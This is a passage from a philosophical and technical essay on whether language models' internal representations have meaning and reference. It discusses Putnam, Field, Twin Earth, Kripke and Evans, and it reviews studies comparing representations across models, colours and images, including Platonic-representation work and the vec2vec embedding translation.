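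Another reply comes from the philosophy of mathematics. *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) discusses Charles Parsons's view that we have to answer questions about what our own words refer to in those same words, so the answer for "27" is simply that it refers to 27. A researcher can't use this reply for a language model, because they are asking about the model's states from outside, and asking the model would only produce more words.

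Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply an argument much like Putnam's to language models. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but a very different interpretation. If that community's text had the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. Putnam's construction shows how the statistics could match, because it makes the same sentences true in both languages.

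Hartry Field had drawn a moderate conclusion in *Logic, Meaning, and Conceptual Role* (1977). He defined conceptual role by probability. Two sentences A and B have the same role for a person if

P(A | C) = P(B | C)

for every sentence C, so that no information would make the person more confident of one than of the other. Field held that a theory of meaning needs both a role and a reference, because the role does not determine the reference. A researcher who takes this view can describe a latent's role in full and leave its extension open, but should call the result one component of a meaning.

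### Four compass points

A small example shows how much relations can settle about meaning. Suppose a model has four states, a, b, c and d, at the corners of a square in activation space, in that order around the edge. A researcher knows that they stand for the four compass points, but not which state stands for which point. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the compass points to the states.

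On a compass, north is opposite south and east is opposite west. To preserve the distances, the researcher can put north at any of the four corners, but south must then go at the opposite corner. East can go at either of the remaining two, and west goes at the last one. This leaves 4 × 2 = 8 assignments, which are the rotations and reflections of the square.

Now suppose an internal relation runs from a to c, and the researcher knows it stands for "colder than". North is colder than south, at least in the northern hemisphere, so a is north and c is south. The two remaining assignments differ only in whether b or d is east. If another relation runs from b to d and stands for "gets the sun earlier in the day than", then b is east and d is west.

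| Relations that the assignment has to preserve | Assignments left if the researcher knows what each relation stands for | Assignments left if the two added relations could each stand for "colder", "warmer", "earlier" or "later" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 |
| Distances | 8 | 8 |
| Distances and the relation from a to c | 2 | 8 |
| Distances and both relations | 1 | 8 |

The last column is more realistic for a researcher who looks only inside the model. The relation from a to c is another pattern in the network, and nobody has told the researcher that it stands for "colder than". It could stand for "warmer than", which would make a south, or "earlier", which would make a east. Each of the 8 assignments fits some interpretation of the two relations, so adding the relations rules out nothing. If a relation could stand for any list of pairs, as in Newman's theorem, the distances would rule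 out nothing either, and all 24 assignments would remain possible.

Even the unique match depended on knowing that the states stood for compass points. They could instead stand for seasons, with a as winter, b as spring, c as summer and d as autumn. Opposite seasons are furthest apart, winter is colder than summer, and spring comes earlier in the year than autumn. The seasons match the four states as well as the compass points do, and also in only one way.

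A defender can reply that a real model has far more than four states. North is also related to Norway, to maps and to directions of travel, and a season is not a direction of travel. Each added relation rules out some natural rival interpretations, so perhaps nothing natural except the compass points fits all the relations. This is a good reason to expect less ambiguity in a large model than in a small one. But it gives no way to exclude unnatural rivals, and Newman's theorem applies to large structures as well.

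Knowing what a few of the representations refer to would settle the correct assignment much faster. If the researcher learns that a is north, 2 assignments remain, and learning that b is east leaves 1. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in which language models saw a few examples that tied words to a real domain and could then map the rest of their structure onto it. They take this as evidence that the models already had the right relations. The study supports that conclusion, but the examples came from outside the models.

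The distances in a trained network are also never exactly equal, so noise will make one of the 8 assignments fit the compass slightly better than the others. A program that searches for the best match will report only that one. A researcher should check how much worse the other seven fit before treating the best match as informative.

### Whether a unique match is enough for reference

Suppose a model's states match the compass points, and no other natural domain fits. The model might refer to the compass points, or it might only have a structure that would suit reference to them. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a match is never sufficient, and cites Newman among those who saw that matches are easy to find. A match helps to fix content only if the system exploits it. The relations between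 the system's states must affect its processing, and the system must succeed at its tasks because of how well those relations match the things in question.

The colours of neurons fail the first condition. Their shades might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the differences in shade. Some relations between activations in language models probably meet it. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that models answer questions about capital cities partly by adding a vector. When they extracted this vector from a question about Poland and added it to activations for other countries, it often moved the models towards the right capital, although it had no effect in 37% of cases.

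The second condition is harder to apply to a model that deals only with text. Its colour states may match colours because they match how people use colour words, which reflects the colours. The model would then succeed by tracking the words, and the match with colours would be a by-product. The same would hold for the compass points, since people's use of "north" and "south" has much the same structure as the directions.

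Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but that, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict the next word that people write. Its internal relations are the same in either case, so they can't determine which task it has. For Williams, its training history does. Pre-training rewards likely continuations, which favours the prediction task, while later training on human ratings rewards answers for being good, which gives some support to the naming task. If so, two models with identical weights and different histories could represent different things, and the world-independent claim is false.

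### Roles that extend beyond the model

Most philosophers who identify meaning with role have not restricted that role to internal relations. Block's *Semantics, conceptual role* (1998) defines the meaning of a representation as its role in an agent's cognitive life, including perception and decisions as well as thought. The role also includes what the representation would do in other circumstances. Millière and Buckner point out that language models do not straightforwardly have the sensory inputs and behavioural outputs that Block required. They add that Block questioned whether a role is a content or only determines one. They also say that statistical correlations might imitate inferential relations without having their normative force, which makes some inferences correct and others mistaken.

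*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) presents evidence that the relations among concepts derived from language models approximate those among human concepts. It treats this as support for conceptual role semantics, but grants that the match could be closer, particularly for real-world grounding and abstract reasoning. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that such a resemblance would not give the models' states the semantic properties of human concepts, since the roles of human concepts themselves rest on bodily experience and social norms. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) is more sympathetic to structural accounts, but it also allows that structure may not be enough to explain how a state comes to be true or false.

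In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) start from Robert Brandom's inferentialism, which explains meaning by the norms that govern inference among the users of a language instead of by representation of the world. They propose that truth for a language model is a kind of consensus, which people help to shape when they rate its answers during training. They acknowledge a tension between Brandom's theory, which concerns the reasons people give one another, and a network that computes with vectors. Their account avoids reference, but it does not make meaning internal to the model. If the norms come from the people who train and use the model, two models with identical weights could differ in meaning because their users hold them to different standards.

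## Measuring how far the relations match across models and the world

Researchers can measure how well the relations among one model's states match the relations in another system, whether or not such relations are enough to fix a meaning. A good match may mean that the two systems represent the same things in similar ways, or that one system's relations follow the structure of something in the world, such as colour. The systems may also match only because they learned from the same data, or from texts and pictures that the same people made. The measurement alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so the interpretation depends on how the researchers set up the comparison.

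### Comparing distances instead of units

Suppose a researcher gives the same items to two networks. Let a_ij be the distance between the first network's states for items i and j, and b_ij the distance between the second network's states for the same two items. The score is the correlation between the two lists of distances, where ā and b̄ are the averages and each sum runs over all pairs of items:

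r = Σ (a_ij − ā)(b_ij − b̄) / √(Σ (a_ij − ā)² · Σ (b_ij − b̄)²)

If one list is a stretched copy of the other, r is 1, and if the lists are unrelated, it is close to 0.

In the earlier example of Churchland's idea, the distances for cat–dog, cat–car and dog–car were 2, 8 and 9 in one network and 20, 78 and 92 in the other. The averages are 6.33 and 63.33, and r is 0.999. But the researcher had to know which state in the second network was for cats, and the table shows what happens if they get this wrong.

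| How the researcher pairs the items | Second network's distances, in the same order | r |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 20, 78, 92 | 0.999 |
| With cat and dog exchanged | 20, 92, 78 | 0.95 |
| With dog and car exchanged | 78, 20, 92 | −0.21 |

The correct pairing scores highest, but swapping cat and dog barely lowers the score, because both animals are far from the car. With only three distances, even unrelated networks could easily correlate by chance.

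Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell used distances in this way to answer the worry that no two networks share contents, first in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) and then in a fuller article in 2000. They trained networks on one categorisation task, varying the input encoding and the number of hidden units. The networks still arranged the items similarly, which supports Churchland's reply to Fodor and Lepore. But they had all learned to sort the same items into the same categories, and that training pushes items of one category together in any network. The result supports shared content among networks with the same training but leaves open how much networks with different training would share. Townsend (2023) later extended the method to test philosophical accounts that explain representation by structural resemblance, including Churchland's.

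Neuroscientists call the method representational similarity analysis. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, used it to compare computational models with brain recordings, since nobody knows which unit of a model corresponds to which recording channel. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such scores can mislead researchers about how the two systems work. For example, if every animal in a set of photographs is furry and every vehicle is shiny, a network that sorts by texture and one that sorts by kind will produce similar distances between the photographs.

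### Colour words and colours

The second set of distances can also come from outside a network. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared colour words in language models with the colours themselves. They used CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. In an existing dataset, 51 people had named each of 330 coloured chips. The researchers kept the 18 most common colour words and placed each one at the average position of the chips given that name.

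The models were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, released between 2018 and 2020. The researchers collected each colour word's vectors from random web sentences, from templates such as "the skirt is red", or from the word alone. They compared the similarities between the word vectors with the similarities between the colours using Kendall's τ, which measures how often two lists agree on which of two values is larger. With web sentences, BERT's best layer scored 0.26, meaning the lists agreed in roughly 63% of comparisons, and ELECTRA's best layer scored 0.25. When the researchers shuffled the colour positions among the words, the correlations were no longer significant.

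Much simpler methods also captured the pattern. FastText, which gives each word a single vector, scored 0.23, and a table counting which words occur within three places of each colour word scored 0.17. In a second test, the researchers fitted a linear map from the word vectors to CIELAB coordinates and subtracted the score of a map fitted to randomly reassigned colours. The best scores were 0.74 to 0.78 for BERT and ELECTRA and 0.70 to 0.72 for the simpler methods. Abdou and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models encode the structure of colour "markedly better" than counts do, but the gap in these scores is small.

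The study supports a weak match with the structure of the world, or at least of human colour vision. The models got this structure from people's writing, so, as Williams argued, they may be tracking the words instead of the colours.

### Worlds rotated by a quarter turn

A model might also match the world because its training text contained the answers. Many web pages have tables that list colour names beside their numerical codes. *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022), the study that Piantadosi and Hill cited, included a control for this.

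The prompt contained small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with a word for the position of the 1, such as "north". The researchers might show the model examples of north, east and northeast, then test it on south, west and southwest. For colours, the model saw the codes and names of the primary and secondary colours and of shades close to one colour, such as red, and had to name colours from elsewhere in the colour space.

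The researchers then repeated the test in altered worlds. In a rotated world, they turned every direction by the same angle, so that "north" might label grids where the 1 was in the east. A model that relies on relations should then infer that "south" labels grids where the 1 is in the west. In a random world, they assigned the words to positions arbitrarily, which destroyed the relations. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers from GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, for words that the prompt had not shown.

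| Words | Guessing among the words for that domain | Original world | Rotated worlds | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms, such as "left" | 16 | 28 | 27 | 13 |
| Compass directions | 13 | 30 | 29 | 8 |
| Colours | 0 | 23 | 21 | 11 |

For the spatial terms, Patel and Pavlick swapped opposite words instead of rotating the grid. The four GPT-2 models mostly did no better than guessing on spatial terms and directions. For GPT-3 on colours, they report more than 40% in their text but 23% in their table. The colour scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", which may explain why GPT-3 got 11% even in the random world.

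GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the original, so it was using relations among the words instead of remembered codes. This is good evidence that its relations match the structure of directions and colours. It also shows that those relations do little to pick out the true directions. If training had already linked "north" to a direction on the grid, the original world should have been easier than the rotated ones. The examples in the prompt linked the words to positions, much as learning what two of the four states stood for settled the compass example in the previous section. Those positions were written as rows of digits, so the experiment connected one kind of text with another.

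### Images and their captions

In 2024, researchers at the University of Copenhagen replied to Bender and Koller that a simple linear map could connect a language model's words with what people see, if language models and vision models had similar structures. They mapped the vectors of vision models, such as MAE (2021), to those of language models, such as Meta's OPT (2022), and used the map to find the words that went with an image. Within each family, larger language models matched the vision models better. The result supports similar structure in the two kinds of model, but fitting the map requires people to provide the correct names for some images, so it depends on knowing what some of the words refer to.

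*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader claim that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways, and that they are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

To test this, one can give a vision model 1,024 images from Wikipedia and a language model their captions. For each item i, let N_X(i) be the k nearest neighbours in the vision model and N_Y(i) the k nearest in the language model. The score, called mutual k-nearest neighbours, is the average overlap between the two sets:

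mKNN = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

With k = 10 and n = 1,024, unrelated models would score about 0.01. This measure doesn't account for how far away the neighbours are. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare similarities across the whole set.

### Correcting the scores for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score higher on some of these measures even when their representations are unrelated. CKA gives unrelated vectors a positive score that grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models therefore have more chances of a high score by luck, with 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

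Their correction shuffles the captions so that images no longer go with their own descriptions, finds the highest score across layers again, and repeats this many times. Let c be the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The corrected score is

corrected = max(0, (observed − c) / (1 − c))

Suppose one pair of models scores 0.40 with c = 0.30, and a pair of larger models scores 0.50 with c = 0.43. The corrected scores are 0.14 and 0.12, so the larger models no longer score higher.

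Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this. It points out that mKNN and CKA differ in two ways at once, since mKNN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It joins all 1,024 items in each model by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models share. All 204 pairs of models shared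 significantly more links than chance would predict, and agreement generally rose with model size.

They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depended on how well the two models agreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log a − log b| / τ)

Here a and b are the two lengths, each divided by a typical distance in its own model, and τ (unrelated to Kendall's τ) sets how strict the comparison is. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 but 0.39 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 1, the scores kept 85.6% of their value for neighbours and 83.0% for links in the tree. At τ = 0.1 they kept 39.2% and 34.9%, and at τ = 0.01 both kept less than 6%. Strict comparisons also weakened the tendency of larger models to agree more.

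If a concept is its place in a network of relations, how much these models share depends on which relations belong to the concept. They share very little if exact distances count, but if only neighbours and links count, they share something, and larger models share more. Neither paper establishes which relations count.

The agreement could come from shared content or from shared data. Some of the vision models were versions of CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. MAE and DINOv2 learned from images alone, so their agreement with language models is more informative. But people choose which photographs to put online and write the text around them, so the images and text may still be related. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to, and that a representation depends on the input data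 as well as the model. If the 1,024 images fell into obvious groups, such as maps, churches and birds, any competent model would tend to find similar neighbours. The two 2026 papers tested language models from 2022 and 2023, so the trend may look different in current ones.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem as a further objection. Suppose a state is active on dogs and also on foxes seen at dusk. It might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or represent "dogs or foxes at dusk" and never be mistaken. If two models share this pattern, their similarity score will be high on either interpretation. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to take into account what models do with their representations in a task.

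*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studies models that predict how a visual scene will change. The researchers connected parts of different models with a simple mapping, a technique called stitching, and for several pairs of good models the combination could still plan. This is better evidence of shared content than a similarity score, because one model's states have to work inside another. Stitching worked less well for some architectures, and because the models had learned the same environment, their shared data could explain the match.

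### Translating between models without pairs

In all of these comparisons, the researcher knew which items corresponded. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked without that information in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They studied embedding models, which turn a passage of text into one vector so that a search engine can find similar passages. Their method, vec2vec, receives a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different texts, and must learn to translate one model's vectors into the other's.

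A translation from model 1 to model 2 has three steps:

F(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

The network A₁ maps the vector x towards a shared space, T processes it in the same way whichever model it came from, and B₂ maps the result into model 2's space. There are no correct translations to train on, so the training uses other requirements. Another network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator is trained to make it fail. A vector translated to the other space and back should return unchanged. The similarities between vectors should also stay the same after translation, which is a version of the comparison of distances.

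To test the translator, the researchers translated the vectors of 8,192 new texts and checked whether the nearest real vector in the second space belonged to the same text. For models with different architectures, it did for 82% to 100% of texts. Accuracy was 0% for untranslated vectors and for another method that was given the set of possible answers. Vectors from models with the same architecture already matched without translation. When the researchers removed the requirement to preserve similarities between vectors, the translator's accuracy fell to 0%.

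The translations were accurate enough to leak information about the original text. For some pairs of models, the researchers reconstructed text from the translated vectors alone, and GPT-4o judged that it revealed something about the original in as many as 80% of 50 company emails.

The method is unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several training runs. In one test, a translator trained with only 10,000 vectors from one of the models was right 1% of the time, compared with 81% for a translator trained with 50,000. On medical records, which are very different from the questions and Wikipedia passages in the training set, accuracy in translating between models with different architectures ranged from 1% to 60%. Translation to and from CLIP, which learned partly from images, was much worse than translation between text models, and it failed completely for some pairs.

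This is strong evidence that text models share a structure, because the translator learned without matched pairs of vectors. But the models all learned from large collections of human text, and the translator's two sets of vectors came from the same collection of questions and answers. Shared training data could explain the whole result. The result also gives no evidence that the structure matches the world. A translator between a model of English and a model of the imaginary English* would work as well as one between two models of English, even though it would pair sentences with different meanings.

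### Identifying neurons from their similarities

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, claims to show that relations inside a network can determine what its neurons represent. He is interested in consciousness and argues that if an experience depends only on the state of a brain, that state can't be open to several interpretations. He measures ambiguity by the conditional entropy H(I|R), the uncertainty that remains about the interpretation I once the representation R is known. The entropy is zero if R allows only one interpretation.

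His networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and each had ten output neurons, one per digit. He shuffled these neurons and tried to recover which was which. For each network, he made a ten-by-ten table of how similar each output neuron's incoming weights were to those of every other. He averaged the tables of five networks whose neurons he had kept in order. Then he tried all 3,628,800 orderings of a test network's neurons and chose the one whose table was closest to the average.

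With dropout, a training method that switches off random units, the procedure identified every neuron in all ten test networks. With standard training, it identified 38%, although the two kinds of network recognised digits about equally well. Guessing would give 10%. For the dropout networks, accuracy rose with the number of neurons used. With two neurons it was 50%, the same as guessing, because the similarity between two neurons is the same in both directions.

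Lässig infers that the relations completely determine what each neuron represents. But the digit labels came from the five reference networks, so his experiment measures how consistently training produces the same pattern of similarities. He acknowledges that he measured H(I|R, C) instead of H(I|R), where the context C includes the dataset, the architecture and the fact that the neurons stand for digits.

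If a researcher built a reference from temperature alarms and applied it to the humidity alarm with identical weights, the procedure would label the humidity alarm's state "heat". It would report no ambiguity, because the match would be perfect. Adding more neurons would not help if the two networks remained identical.

Lässig thinks the need for context is a practical limitation. He trained a classifier to tell from a network's output weights whether the network had learned MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The classifier was 99.8% accurate for dropout networks. He suggests that a decoder trained on many kinds of network might also work out the context. It might, but only because it had been trained on correctly labelled networks from each context. The experiment supports shared structure among networks with similar training, but it isn't evidence that someone without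 labelled networks could interpret that structure.

### Where the second structure comes from

A similarity measure quantifies how well two structures match, but someone still has to choose the second structure. They also have to specify how its parts correspond to the model's, unless an algorithm finds the correspondence.

| Comparison | Second structure | What linked its parts to the model's |
|---|---|---|
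| Laakso and Cottrell | Another network with the same task | The same items as input |
| Abdou and colleagues | Perceived distances between colours | People's names for coloured chips |
| Patel and Pavlick | Positions in a grid, or colour codes | Examples in the prompt |
| Gröger and colleagues; You and colleagues | A vision model's vectors for images | Captions |
| Jha and colleagues | Another text model's vectors | A search by the translator, using texts from one collection |
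| Lässig | The average of five labelled networks | A search over orderings |

The searches by Jha and colleagues and by Lässig come closest to supporting the world-independent claim, because nobody had to pair the parts. But in both cases the second structure was another network that people had already interpreted. A translator can show that two vectors correspond without showing what either refers to. Lässig's reference network had digit names attached, and his procedure carried them over to new networks.

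A researcher could weaken this dependence by offering several structures from different domains and checking whether the right one fits best. For four states that seem to stand for the compass points, the candidates should include the seasons, which fitted the earlier example equally well. For colour words, they could include other three-dimensional spaces with 18 items each, with a program searching for the best pairing in each case. The second-best score would then matter as much as the best. The test would be easy to pass if there were few candidates, and the researcher would still choose them.

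## Checking whether the representations refer anyway

A researcher can label a latent "water" without saying what, if anything, it refers to, but this doesn't show that it refers to nothing. For "unicorn", the researcher can say that the extension is empty, though the evidence for this comes from zoology and not from the model. Water, the mathematician Peano and the Golden Gate Bridge exist, and a model's states may refer to them whether or not anyone says so.

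Measuring how well two structures match can't establish whether a network's representations refer, because someone must already know what one of the structures stands for. Answering the question requires a theory of what makes a word or a state refer. According to the most influential theories, reference depends on things outside the speaker.

### Twin Earth

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except for one liquid. The liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water", but it has a different chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviated as XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. An Earth speaker and his double on Twin Earth would have had the same thoughts and said the same things about "water". Yet Putnam held that the Earth speaker's word referred to H₂O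 and his double's to XYZ, as they do today.

Philosophers had assumed that a speaker's inner state fixes what a word means to them and that meaning determines extension. Twin Earth shows that these assumptions can't both be true. Putnam kept the link between meaning and extension, and concluded that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker, a view called externalism.

Critics pointed out that human bodies contain water, so the doubles could not be exact copies. Language models don't have this problem. Suppose engineers on each planet train a model on everything people there had written by 1750. The two collections of text match word for word, so with the same starting weights and settings the models will be identical, including their "water" latents. If the latents refer at all, an externalist will say that one refers to H₂O and the other to XYZ. The two alarm networks, one trained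 on temperature and the other on humidity, were a simpler example of this.

A researcher might hope to avoid the question by labelling both latents "the clear, drinkable liquid that fills the lakes". In Carnap's terms, this label gives the function f, but Putnam and Kripke argued that the Earth word "water" has the function g:

f(w) = whatever clear, drinkable liquid fills the lakes in world w

g(w) = H₂O in world w

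One argument is that if water is H₂O, a world with XYZ instead of H₂O in its lakes has no water in them. If that is right, the researcher's label does not give the intension of "water", and giving it would mean saying what the liquid is.

In the 1980s, Fodor suggested that the doubles still share a narrow content, a function from a speaker's surroundings to what the word refers to there. For "water", it gives H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. A researcher could attribute this shared content to both latents. It determines an extension only relative to a planet, so it is less than an intension in Frege's or Carnap's sense.

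### Six positions on language models

Twin Earth assumes that the speakers refer to something. Whether a language model does is a separate dispute, which Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts with four yes-or-no questions. The first is whether a model has inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text. The second and third are whether it has referential semantics because of internal causes, such as a structure that matches the world, or because of external causes, such as its training data and developers. The fourth is whether external causes give reference only to chatbots, which learn from people's feedback. These questions allow sixteen combinations of answers, or twelve if the last two can't both be answered yes. Søgaard finds that people have defended five of the combinations, and he argues for a sixth.

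Søgaard places Bender and Koller among those who deny that models have any semantics, and Piantadosi and Hill among those who allow them only inferential semantics. He had earlier argued that structural similarity gives models reference. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), and Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, hold that models' words refer because the models belong to chains of communication. Patrick Butlin (2021) and Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), hold that reference depends on feedback.

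An intensional reading of a representation is complete if the representation has the stated meaning and no referent. It is true but incomplete if the representation has that meaning and also refers to something. It is false if the representation doesn't have that meaning.

| Position | Intensional reading |
|---|---|
| No semantics | False |
| Inferential semantics only | Complete |
| Inferential semantics, and reference through internal structure | Incomplete but true |
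| Inferential semantics, and reference through chains of communication | Incomplete but true, with exceptions for names and words like "water" |
| Inferential semantics for all models, and reference for chatbots only | Complete for other models, incomplete but true for chatbots |
| Inferential semantics, and reference through both internal and external causes | Incomplete but true, with the same exceptions |

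Søgaard doubts that anybody holds the view in the top row. Models draw inferences about text they have never seen, and most are too small to have memorised their training data. He suspects that people who say models have only syntax mean that models lack referential semantics. If so, Bender and Koller would not object to a researcher who labels a latent "unicorn" and means only its inferential role, though they might not call that role a meaning.

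### Borrowing reference from a community

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models can refer in the same way as people who pick up a name from others, because the models' training text consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had never heard of Peano, and her only belief about him is false, since the proof was Gödel's. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she still refers to Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him.

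Koch explains the theory behind this argument, which is Kripke's. Someone first fixes the reference of a name, for example by naming a baby, and speakers then pass the name on. Kripke added that anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. The philosopher Fintan Mallory objects that a chatbot can't meet this condition, because it doesn't intentionally repeat anything.

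Koch accepts, for the sake of argument, that models have no mental states. He replies that people rarely have any particular intention when they use a name they already know, and only need to have no intention of using it differently. A system without intentions meets that condition automatically. Learning a name, however, requires something to connect a speaker's later uses with earlier ones. An intention does this in people, and Koch argues that a language model's design can do it instead, because engineers build the model to use words as its training text does. A system that engineers had trained to depart from human usage wouldn't qualify.

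Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, objects that training uses people's posts as data about which words follow which, not as sentences about anything. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it makes no difference what Kant meant. Part of his evidence is ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is weak support, but nobody disputes that models learn by predicting tokens.

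The comparison with counting is not quite fair, however. A model can write a new sentence about Peano that depends on what people have written about him, and nobody could do that with a count of "and". But a photocopier also reproduces names because people wrote them down, and that doesn't make it a member of a linguistic community. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a copied text carries its human author's meaning, while a model's new sentence may say something no person ever thought. We therefore can't explain how the model's words could have a meaning by saying that they have their author's. The difference between copied and new text also doesn't show that the model is a user of the name, as Lucy is.

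Koch's claim is limited to semantic reference, which is what a word stands for. He doesn't argue that the model itself refers to anyone, as a speaker does when they have a particular person in mind.

#### Which words the argument covers

Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy replied to Mandelkern and Linzen in a 2024 paper subtitled "An internalist rejoinder". According to Søgaard, they argue that externalism can't explain reference in general, though they seem to accept it for some parts of speech, and they conclude that models have only inferential semantics. If they are right, a name in a model's output might refer while most of the other words do not.

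Koch extends the argument beyond names to what the philosopher Christian Nimtz calls paradigm terms, words whose reference people fix by pointing to samples and applying the word to everything of the same type. "Gold" and "tiger" are examples, and Koch includes social terms such as "money" and "point guard". If people can pass these words on as they pass on names, a model can inherit their reference too.

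That would cover many of the labels researchers use, but not "unicorn", since nobody ever had a sample. Kripke argued that no possible animal would count as a unicorn, because the stories don't contain enough detail to determine which of many possible species they describe. On that view, Carnap's function gives the empty set for both "unicorn" and "gryphon" in every world. A researcher who accepts Kripke's view has to use something finer than Carnap's intensions, such as conceptual role, to distinguish a "unicorn" latent from a "gryphon" latent. Inheritance gives neither latent a referent, so an intensional reading of them could still be complete.

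For names, the argument is a problem for the idea that representations can be read as concepts without saying what they refer to. If Kripke is right, "Barack Obama" picks out the same man in every possible world, so its intension is a function that always gives Obama, and no one can state that function without saying whom it picks out. "The winner of the 2008 US presidential election" expresses a different function, because somebody else could have won. A researcher who accepts this account and labels a latent "Barack Obama" has therefore already stated a referent. The researcher can describe the information the model associates with the name without stating a referent, but on Kripke's view that information is not the name's meaning.

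#### From words to internal states

Kripke's theory is about words, and latents are not words. Koch also considers a theory by Gareth Evans that may be easier to apply to latents. Evans held that a name refers to the main causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Koch suggests that a model's counterpart to this information is its stored data about which words tend to surround the name. Interpretability researchers study stored information of this kind.

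Evans's theory and Kripke's can give different answers about what a name refers to. Suppose most texts that mention a minor chemist mistakenly describe her sister's work. On Kripke's account, the model's use of the chemist's name refers to the chemist, but on Evans's it may refer to the sister, since the information came from her. To decide between these answers, a researcher would need to know which theory is correct. They would also need to know where the texts came from, which they cannot learn from the weights.

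### Functions acquired through training

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a model's vectors could have a meaning that doesn't depend on people interpreting them. They adapt the question from Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Harnad illustrated the problem in 1990 with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more symbols.

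Researchers propose various kinds of grounding as a way out, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word's representation to representations from perception or movement.
- Relational grounding connects it to representations of other words.
- Communicative grounding connects it to what the people in a conversation have agreed to mean.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of facts, such as a database.
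- Referential grounding connects it to the thing in the world.

The first four kinds of grounding connect representations with other representations, so they don't explain how any of them came to be about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that only referential grounding solves this problem. They make an exception for logical words such as "and", which don't stand for things, so their role in inferences may be all there is to their meaning. On this view, an intensional reading that relies only on relations inside the model is false for nearly every other label.

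So the Golden Gate Bridge latent shows sensorimotor grounding, because it responds to photographs as well as text and so connects words with images. CLIP has sensorimotor grounding too, but Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its training gives it referential grounding, since it rewards only matching pictures with captions correctly. They have the same doubt about giving a language model a robot body without training the model on how well the robot's actions turn out.

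#### What makes a state refer

Their account of referential grounding has three conditions. A state must carry information about something, the system must use the state because it carries that information, and the state must have the function of carrying it. On the theory they adopt, functions come from history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive and reproduce. Some neurons in the visual cortex likewise have the function of detecting edges. When an illusion makes them respond although there is no edge, the response misrepresents the scene only because they have that function.

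A model trained on text has only indirect contact with things, but most people have only indirect contact with enriched uranium and can still refer to it. The harder question is whether a system trained to predict tokens has any function that concerns the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is about post-training. People compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one, and an algorithm then changes the weights to make such answers more likely. This process keeps internal states that help because they track the facts, so those states acquire the function of tracking those facts. A false answer is then a failure, even if it is the kind of thing people often write.

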